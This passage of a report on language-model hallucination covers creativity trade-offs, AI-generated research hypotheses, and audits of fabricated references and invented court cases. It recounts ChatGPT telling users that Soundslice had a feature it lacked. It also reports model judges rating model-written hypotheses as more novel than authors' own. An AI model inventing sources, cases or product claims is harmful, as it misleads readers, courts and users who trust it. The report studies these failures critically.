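A more debatable use is generating data that show what measurements look like when there is no effect, so that researchers can tell whether a real result stands out. Burger argues that hallucinations would mostly make these data more varied, so researchers would miss some real effects rather than announce false ones. The argument fails if the model instead generates values that are too similar, because ordinary results will then stand out and look like real effects.

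## Speculative research ideas and the link between hallucination and creativity

A computer can check a set of points almost instantly, but testing a research idea can take years, so people often judge ideas by how original and plausible they look. Language models now supply many of these ideas. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Those exploring new directions often asked the model to suggest what to investigate. If the same tendency leads a model to state falsehoods and to produce new ideas, making models more factual could make them less inventive.

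### Do methods that reduce errors also reduce variety?

Psychologists distinguish divergent creativity, which means producing many different ideas, from convergent creativity, which means finding an answer that fits. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, measured both while applying three methods meant to reduce hallucination:

- In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft, answers them and then revises.
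- DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, uses the fact that a model processes text in a series of layers. It compares the next word predicted at a late layer with the prediction at an earlier one, and favours words that gain probability between the two.
- Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model relevant documents before it answers.

Five open models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral families attempted 199 programming problems, with more and more of the usual techniques banned. A program counted towards the convergent score if it worked and avoided the banned techniques. The divergent score was the share of a program's techniques that appeared in none of about 30 human solutions. Three of the models also wrote stories, which scored well for divergence if they seldom repeated a phrase of two, three or four words.

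Chain of Verification raised the divergent scores of most models. On programs, the gain was 2–4% for two models and about 12.5% for the smallest LLaMA model. On stories, it was about 2–8%. DoLa lowered divergent scores, mostly by less than 3%, although the smallest model's score on stories fell by about 8%. Retrieval, which the researchers tried only on programs, had no consistent effect. Convergent scores hardly changed. These percentages are relative, so a 5% gain would take a score from 0.40 to 0.42.

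Banerjee and colleagues had expected all three methods to suppress creativity. Their results suggest that reducing errors doesn't have to suppress it, but the researchers did not measure whether the methods made the models more factual on these tasks. Chain of Verification makes a model reconsider its answer, and reconsidering it for any other reason might add as much variety. The divergent scores are also loose measures. They count unusual techniques even if the program doesn't work, and they would give a string of random words nearly full marks as a story because it would hardly ever repeat a phrase.

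The researchers suspected that DoLa reduces variety because it subtracts the predictions of early layers, where they found the strongest links with creativity. When they amplified the five layers most closely linked with creativity and suppressed the five least linked, divergent scores rose in LLaMA and Qwen models and convergent scores did not fall. They did not report the effect on factual accuracy.

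### Changing a model from the inside

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, measured accuracy. In two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they first disabled small components one at a time by replacing each one's output with its average. They then identified the ten components in each model whose loss most reduced the model's scores for creative stories.

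They then asked the models factual questions with each of these components disabled. For several of the ten, this improved accuracy far more than disabling any one of 200 random components usually did. For example, Llama had said the largest volcano in the solar system was on Venus, but it correctly answered Mars when one component was disabled. The models' answers stayed about the same length, and their general ability to predict text hardly changed. However, the researchers gave results only for the components with standout gains, so the effect does not hold for every component linked with creativity.

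Their second method was steering, which changes a model's internal state, a long list of numbers at each layer. The researchers had each model write stories from 50 creative prompts and 50 plain ones, then subtracted the average state for the plain stories from that for the creative ones. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's state pushes it towards creative writing, and subtracting it pushes the model away. The table shows the results for trivia questions and stories. The "surprise" score for stories measures how far the meaning shifts from one sentence to the next.

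| Steering | Llama, correct answers | Llama, surprise | Qwen, correct answers | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (away from creativity) | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1.5 | 47.1% | 0.049 | 38.3% | 0.077 |
| +2 (towards creativity) | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

From one end of the steering range to the other, accuracy clearly falls and surprise rises. But at +1.5, both models were less accurate than without steering, and their stories were no more surprising. At +2, Qwen lost 11 points of accuracy and gained only 5% in surprise. Even that gain may not be an improvement, because a disjointed story can also score well on surprise.

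The researchers also built a "hallucination" direction from the difference between the models' states when they answered wrongly and when they answered correctly. They compared it with the creativity direction using the same calculation as for the rows of colour words, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 0.74 for Qwen and 0.69 for Llama. A direction for positive and negative film reviews did not line up this way with either the hallucination or the creativity direction.

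Glazer and colleagues conclude that targeting these components or directions to reduce hallucination will also reduce creativity at least somewhat. That is probably true of the methods they used, but the trade-off may be avoidable. The two directions have a similarity of 0.74, so the part of the creativity direction at right angles to the hallucination direction is √(1 − 0.74²) = 0.67 times as long as the whole. Steering along that part alone might make stories more creative without making answers less accurate, but the researchers did not report trying it.

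Letting the model look things up or say "I don't know" can also reduce false statements without changing these components, although "I don't know" would have counted as a wrong answer in these tests. A user could also steer a model while it suggests ideas and stop steering while it checks them. Glazer and colleagues suggest separating creative and factual modes, and leave open whether the same trade-off exists for scientific ideas.

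### When is a hallucination "intelligent"?

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, tried to count good hallucinations in scientific ideas separately from bad ones. Their benchmark, HIC-Bench, has 100 tasks in ten fields. One task is to design a way to reduce traffic with quantum levitation. Six models answered each task ten times, using at most 70 tokens (about 50 words) per answer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for originality, feasibility and value.

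An answer is an "intelligent hallucination" if it scores at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. It is a "defective hallucination" if the judges find that it contradicts the facts, contains fabrications or fails to address the question. An intelligent hallucination doesn't have to contain a falsehood, so a sound, original design for a bulletproof vest would count as one, although most people would call it a good idea. An answer about working with local governments counted as defective because it did not address the question about levitating vehicles, though it may well be true.

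The benchmark's overall score combines the share of intelligent answers, I, with the share of defective ones, D:

score = 0.6 × I + 0.4 × (1 − D − I) = 0.4 + 0.2 × I − 0.4 × D

A model that always gave dull but accurate answers would score 40%, more than the 38.6% GPT-4o mini scored with the standard prompt. The two shares, which the table gives for GPT-4o, are more informative than the total score.

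| Condition | "Intelligent" | "Defective" | Average feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | 9.6% | 1.3% | 3.86 |
| Strict prompt, less random output | 7.1% | 0.6% | 3.82 |
| Strict prompt with reference text | 7.9% | 0.1% | 3.83 |
| Relaxed prompt | 18.6% | 0.5% | 3.73 |

Lowering randomness and adding reference text reduced both intelligent and defective answers. The relaxed prompt, which no longer told the model to keep to current science and be logically rigorous, increased the number of intelligent answers and reduced the number of defective ones in all six models. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that creativity and correctness can improve together. But although the answers were more original, the judges rated them less feasible on average in all six models.

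Since an intelligent hallucination doesn't have to be false, these results are weak evidence about whether falsehoods are valuable. They show that some prompts lead to answers that two language models rate more highly, and both of these judges were also among the six models being tested. People who reviewed 600 of the answers agreed with about 76 of the 89 that the judges had called intelligent, so the judges' ratings were not wildly off. But reading a 50-word description of a new kind of vehicle doesn't establish whether it would work.

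### Speculation followed by criticism

*Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2026) describes an upper-secondary student's project that assigns speculation and criticism to different models. One model, set to high randomness, proposes hypotheses, and another criticises them using web searches. A third condenses the criticism and sends it back to the first. After eight rounds, a final evaluator rates the remaining hypotheses. The system also uses "lateral lenses", prompts to consider the problem from the viewpoint of other disciplines.

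The study compared the full system with five simpler versions in 180 runs on two problems, desalinating seawater and breaking a parliamentary deadlock. A hypothesis counted as valid if it was specific, logically possible, feasible according to the evaluator model, and not a near-duplicate of another. Originality was the distance, measured by word counts, from the nearest hypothesis that direct prompting or self-revision had produced for the same problem. All figures are averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

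| Version | Valid | Feasible | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Model revises its own answer | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Full system | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Full system without the filter that condenses criticism | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Full system without web search | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Full system without lateral lenses | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

In one run, a direct prompt led to a proposal for pumping seawater with magnetic fields, which would not remove the salt. The full system's proposal was to trap water in ice-like crystals that exclude salt and float to the surface. Rodríguez Álvarez concludes that hallucination can be useful when speculation goes through criticism, filtering and evaluation, but not when people accept it directly.

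The figures support part of this. Direct prompting produced the fewest feasible hypotheses, so some kind of revision seems to help. But letting a model revise its own answer produced more valid hypotheses than the full system, and so did removing the filter. The test covered only two problems, so either difference might disappear on a third. The originality scores also disadvantage direct prompting, because they compare its hypotheses with others from the same method, which are likely to use similar words.

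More importantly, the study compared ways of organising the work and did not vary how much the first model speculated while keeping everything else the same. To find out whether speculation itself helps, researchers would have to put cautious and speculative proposals through the same criticism and see which did better.

### Authors judge ideas about their own puzzles

Scientists already working on a problem are among the best placed to judge hypotheses about it. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the researchers behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge AI-generated hypotheses about the problems they were studying. A language model extracted the puzzle and background from each paper, leaving out the researchers' own hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses, and each researcher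 received five to rate.

The 6,749 scientists who took part rated ideas on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. After the researchers removed careless responses, 25,139 sets of ratings remained. Probability counted about two and a half times as much as novelty in predicting how willing scientists were to pursue an idea. They also preferred hypotheses similar to their own, and rated these as more probable but less novel. The scientists may be too cautious, but a model that produces more novel ideas does not necessarily produce ideas they want to test.

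The models also rarely hypothesized that an expected effect does not exist. Only 0.8% of the papers proposed such a hypothesis, and each model's rate was much lower. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper did propose one, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues think one reason may be that journals publish mostly positive findings, which then fill the models' training data.

Bao and colleagues then asked three models to rate the hypotheses using the same instructions as the scientists. None of the models' ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 for any quality. At a correlation of 0.35, if both sets of ratings follow a normal distribution, the scientists would rate a model's top tenth of ideas only about 0.6 standard deviations above average. They would rate their own top tenth about 1.75 standard deviations above average.

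The models gave most ideas fairly good marks, while scientists rated weak ones harshly. The models also rated model-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings don't support this preference. Simpler measures of novelty, such as how rare an idea's phrases are or how far its meaning is from other texts, did little better than chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel.

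The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which could have affected their ratings. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the ideas, even though they rated them no less novel, feasible or probable.

### Better judges of what experts like

The models used as judges in that study are no longer the best available, and newer ones agree more closely with experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts rated 72 research ideas. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves. On soundness, however, Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another.

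*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports a similar result for 50 proposals. Its two experts' scores correlated at 0.56, and the best three model judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. This comparison slightly favors the models, because an average of two opinions is less noisy than one. A third expert whose scores correlated at 0.56 with each of the other two experts' would correlate with their average at 0.56 ÷ √((1 + 0.56) ÷ 2) = 0.63.

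*Ideation Arena* (2026), a larger test, was less favourable. It collected over 6,000 votes from 105 researchers, who compared proposals in pairs without knowing where they came from. Fourteen model judges matched the researchers' preferences on overall quality between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time. They did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%, although soundness and feasibility matter most if someone has to carry out the idea.

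Expert judgment isn't a very reliable standard either. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts who compared the same pair of AI-written research reports agreed on the better one only 58% of the time. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on scientists' ratings, and in biology it correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel. Such a model could help sort ideas, but it learns what scientists currently like, not which hypotheses turned out to be true.

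A high novelty score would be weak evidence of usefulness even if every expert agreed with it, because novelty depends on what people have already proposed and not on whether the idea works when someone tries it. An idea may be new because everyone who understands the subject can see why it would fail. Suppose 10% of familiar ideas succeed and 5% of novel ones do. Choosing only novel ideas over familiar ones would halve the success rate. That could still be worthwhile if a novel success were more than twice as valuable, but a novelty score measures neither the success rate nor the value.

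### More ideas than experiments

For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. According to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, nearly half also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. These are the scientists' own impressions, and they do not show whether the untested hypotheses came from AI or were worth testing. They do suggest that many laboratories are not held back by a shortage of ideas.

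A hypothetical laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test ten, of which one succeeds. If a language model raises the supply to 30 a month of the same quality, the laboratory still tests ten and gets one success, and its backlog grows by 20 a month. If it could pick out hypotheses that succeed 20% of the time, it would get two successes a month. Extra ideas therefore help this laboratory only if it can tell which are better before testing them, and a score that mainly reflects how original an idea sounds may not help with that.

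Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes one prominent success, an AI system called Robin from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Robin found a possible treatment for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. But a few such successes cannot show how often these systems are right without a count of the ideas that failed or were never tested.

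Testing ideas in experiments would supply that number and reveal problems that are hard to see on paper. *IdeaTaste* (2026) notes that an idea can look original yet fail in execution, and therefore had reviewers rate feasibility and expected success as well as the usual qualities. Those ratings are still predictions, which researchers could test by choosing ideas at random, including some with low scores, and deciding in advance what would count as success. If they tested only the highest-scoring ideas, they could not tell whether the low-scoring ones would have done just as well.

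To learn whether hallucination helps, researchers would need to compare ideas from the same model in a cautious and a speculative setting, without telling the experimenters which setting produced each idea. If 5% of the cautious ideas and 10% of the speculative ones would succeed, they would have to test about 435 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible if a computer can test each idea in an hour, but hardly feasible if each idea needs a year in the laboratory.

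## Fabricated references, and a product feature that did not exist

Invented references now appear in thousands of scientific papers and court filings because many people cite, review and read references without looking them up. Anyone can usually find out whether a paper exists by searching for its title, while testing a research idea can take a year in the laboratory.

### Counting papers that do not exist

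In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review. These came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a random tenth of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed journal papers.

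The researchers looked for titles that do not exist, in three steps:

1. Software searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic references, and the researchers corrected titles that the software had misread. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They searched Google Scholar for the rest. They accepted a reference if they found a clear match or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

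A real reference may go unmatched because it is badly formatted or because no catalogue lists it. So rather than judge individual references, Zhao and colleagues treated the unmatched rate before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as their method's error rate, and counted only the rise above it. For example, if 1% of references had been unmatched in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% were hallucinated in 2025. The table gives their actual estimates for August 2025.

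| Collection | Share of references hallucinated | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. If the trend continued to the end of 2025, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references that year.

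This estimate assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. It would be too high if, for example, catalogues had become slower to list new papers, and too low if several papers repeated the same invented title, which could then pass the third step. Across arXiv's subfields, the hallucination rate correlated at 0.44 with signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

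Because fabricated references are so rare, small errors in the method can greatly distort the estimate. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) corrects the 17% rate that its first version reported for survey papers about AI. The true rate of fabricated references in 50 such surveys was about 0.14%, and the rest came from how the software extracted and classified citations.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used software to flag 2,530 suspicious references in 56,381 papers from AI and computer security conferences, then checked them by hand. Only 739 (29%) were invalid, and some of those were human mistakes. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real paper, probably because a conference website supplied it to anyone who clicked "cite". The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

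Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led another audit of PubMed Central. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026. Topaz's group found that the share rose most sharply in mid-2024.

The total number of fabricated references is much less certain than the rise, because the two audits differ widely on scale. The librarian Aaron Tay reports that Topaz's group identified 4,046 in all. That is about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. One reason may be that Topaz's group checked references that had PubMed identifiers, which invented references may well lack.

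### Who cites them

Zhao and colleagues found hallucinated references spread across many papers, with a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reader therefore can't rely on the rest of the list to show that a reference is invented.

Rates of fabricated references were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and among people writing alone or in small teams. The last-named author on papers with fabricated references, who in many fields is the senior one, had usually published less before 2023 than last-named authors on similar papers, 62% less on arXiv and 27% less in PubMed Central. By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as the others.

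The invented references often credit real scientists. Those whom the researchers could identify had, on average, 69% more publications than scientists named in comparable real references. A well-known name probably makes an invented reference look more credible, and the reference credits that scientist with work that nobody did.

Moderators at arXiv reject some of these papers, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references get through. They also checked the later journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and about 85% of the hallucinated references were still there.

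### Invented cases in court

In the first well-known court case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers had filed a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had found 2,334 such cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think the total is very large, all things considered.

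His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It omits invented cases that nobody noticed, so it cannot show what share of filings contain them.

Penalties vary widely. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. A false citation gives the court no reason to accept an argument, but Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file them still win because they were right on the merits.

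In November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for citing four invented cases and for other violations. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the opposing side pointed out the problem about two weeks after she filed her brief. When the federal court asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases. At a hearing, she offered three other cases, some with similar names, before admitting that she had used AI and could not find the original four. The federal court had already ordered her to pay $7,500.

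### What a reference is for

A reference tells readers where to find the evidence for a claim so that they can check it. Readers who never check still tend to take the reference as a sign that somebody has. They tend to trust an invented reference in the same way, even though the paper does not exist. Its title, authors, journal and year all look right because a model can learn the usual form of a reference without having a real paper to refer to.

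An invented reference makes a false statement more misleading, because readers who might otherwise ask how the author knows it see what looks like a source. The imagined passages used for search do not mislead readers this way, because the system replaces them with real documents before anyone reads the results.

Models invent references mostly when someone asks for them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that ten models gave no formal citations in 3,030 replies to prompts that did not request any. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references, between 14% and 95% were hallucinated, depending on the model. Asking a model for sources may therefore only make its answer look more trustworthy.

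Finding the title in a catalogue is also becoming a weaker check, and the safest check is to open the document. Google Scholar can list a work just because other papers cite it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for publications that do not exist.

Opening a cited source also shows whether it supports the claim. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short letter from 1980, which said that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Authors have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 study found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that it covered only hospital patients. The letter is real, so a search for its title would not have revealed the problem.

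### How often people check

In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, 39 said they copy formatted references into their papers without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them. Among 30 reviewers, 23 said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected that a reference was fake. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true figures may be worse.

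Fang and colleagues surveyed 203 reviewers in AI and human–computer interaction. Lack of time was the most common obstacle to checking whether references support an author's claims (88%), followed by difficulty finding the relevant passage (63%). Only 14 of the 188 who read reviewer guidelines had seen detailed instructions on checking references. The sample is a small share of the 6,455 people invited, and those who answered may care more about references than most reviewers.

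Another twelve reviewers said in interviews that they concentrate on checking references that support a paper's main claims and often skip those in the background section. One said that only three to five of a hundred cited papers might really matter.

This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it will miss most invented references. Suppose a paper has 80 references, one of them invented, and each of three reviewers looks up five at random. The chance that at least one of them looks up the invented reference is

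1 − (75 ÷ 80)³ ≈ 18%

If the invented reference is in the background section, the chance is probably lower still.

### The feature that ChatGPT made up

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into music that people can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025), who helps develop the site, describes how he discovered a false claim about it. He regularly checks its error logs to see which images the scanner reads badly. Among the usual photographs, he began to find screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a simple guitar notation typed with ordinary keyboard characters.

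The scanner had never supported this notation, and for weeks Holovaty could not understand why people were uploading it. Then he tried ChatGPT and found that it was telling users to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it played.

The company considered posting notices that ChatGPT was wrong. Instead, it built an importer for ASCII tablature and changed the text in its scanning system to tell people about it. Holovaty writes that the importer had been near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write in 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) commented that building it was easier than getting OpenAI to correct ChatGPT.

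Holovaty was glad to add a tool that helps people, but felt the company's "hand was forced in a weird way". He wondered whether anyone should develop features in response to misinformation.

His doubt is reasonable, but the company was not relying on the misinformation. Holovaty knew that ChatGPT's claim was false. He learned from the uploads, which showed that people had tablature and wanted to hear it. The uploads would have been equally good evidence if the users had got the idea from a misprint in a magazine.

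The uploads are weaker evidence of demand for the feature. ChatGPT had sent users to the site, so some may have tried the feature only because it sounded easy. Holovaty does not report how many people used the importer afterwards or what it cost to build.

ChatGPT's claim is now true only because Soundslice added the feature, and ChatGPT is no more accurate about other products than before. Soundslice could do this because it controls its own website, whereas a lawyer cannot make an invented precedent real by writing the missing decision.

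### Who pays when nobody checks

Holovaty could easily check ChatGPT's claim because he knew what his own product did. The users did not know, so they believed the claim, created accounts and found that their uploads failed. Each lost perhaps a few minutes, and Soundslice looked bad for lacking a feature it had never advertised.

An author can usually check a reference faster than anyone else. Someone who has read a paper can open it again in a minute, but a stranger who cannot find it has to keep searching until they are confident that it does not exist. Sixteen people took about a month to review the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' software had flagged, or about an hour per reference if they worked full-time.

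Lawyers can look up cases in free tools such as the Free Law Project's, which Hicks describes. An answer from another AI system is not enough to verify a citation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve documents before answering.

When a lawyer doesn't check citations, the opposing side and the court have to. AFP quotes Judge Linda Kevins of New York warning that this wastes their time and money and may harm the reputation of judges named as authors of the fake opinions. Courts sometimes make the lawyer repay the cost. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.

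Such orders can make checking cheaper than not checking. Suppose that looking up every case in a brief takes an hour worth $300, and that one unchecked brief in 50 contains an invented case. If the only consequence were a $7,500 penalty like the one in Ohio, not checking would cost the lawyer an average of 7,500 ÷ 50 = $150 a brief, less than the cost of checking. If the lawyer also had to repay $39,000, the average would rise to 46,500 ÷ 50 = $930. But the order works only if the lawyer pays. The New York judge noted that the lawyer had given his opponents the "runaround" when they tried to collect, and the Ohio lawyer had paid nothing towards her penalty by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

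In science, fabricated references harm readers who search for a paper that was never written or believe a claim because of it. Few of these readers can get compensation from the author. Since 2026, arXiv has threatened authors with a one-year suspension, but only for what its scientific director, quoted by CERN Courier (2026), calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

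Soundslice learned of the false claim because failed uploads appeared in its error logs, but a reader who overlooks an invented reference leaves no record. Journals could create one by searching for every reference when an author submits a paper. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 66 of the 94 researchers strongly supported such checks. Most of the references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged were valid, so journals should not reject papers automatically. They could ask the author to supply each missing document, which should be easy for anyone who has read it.
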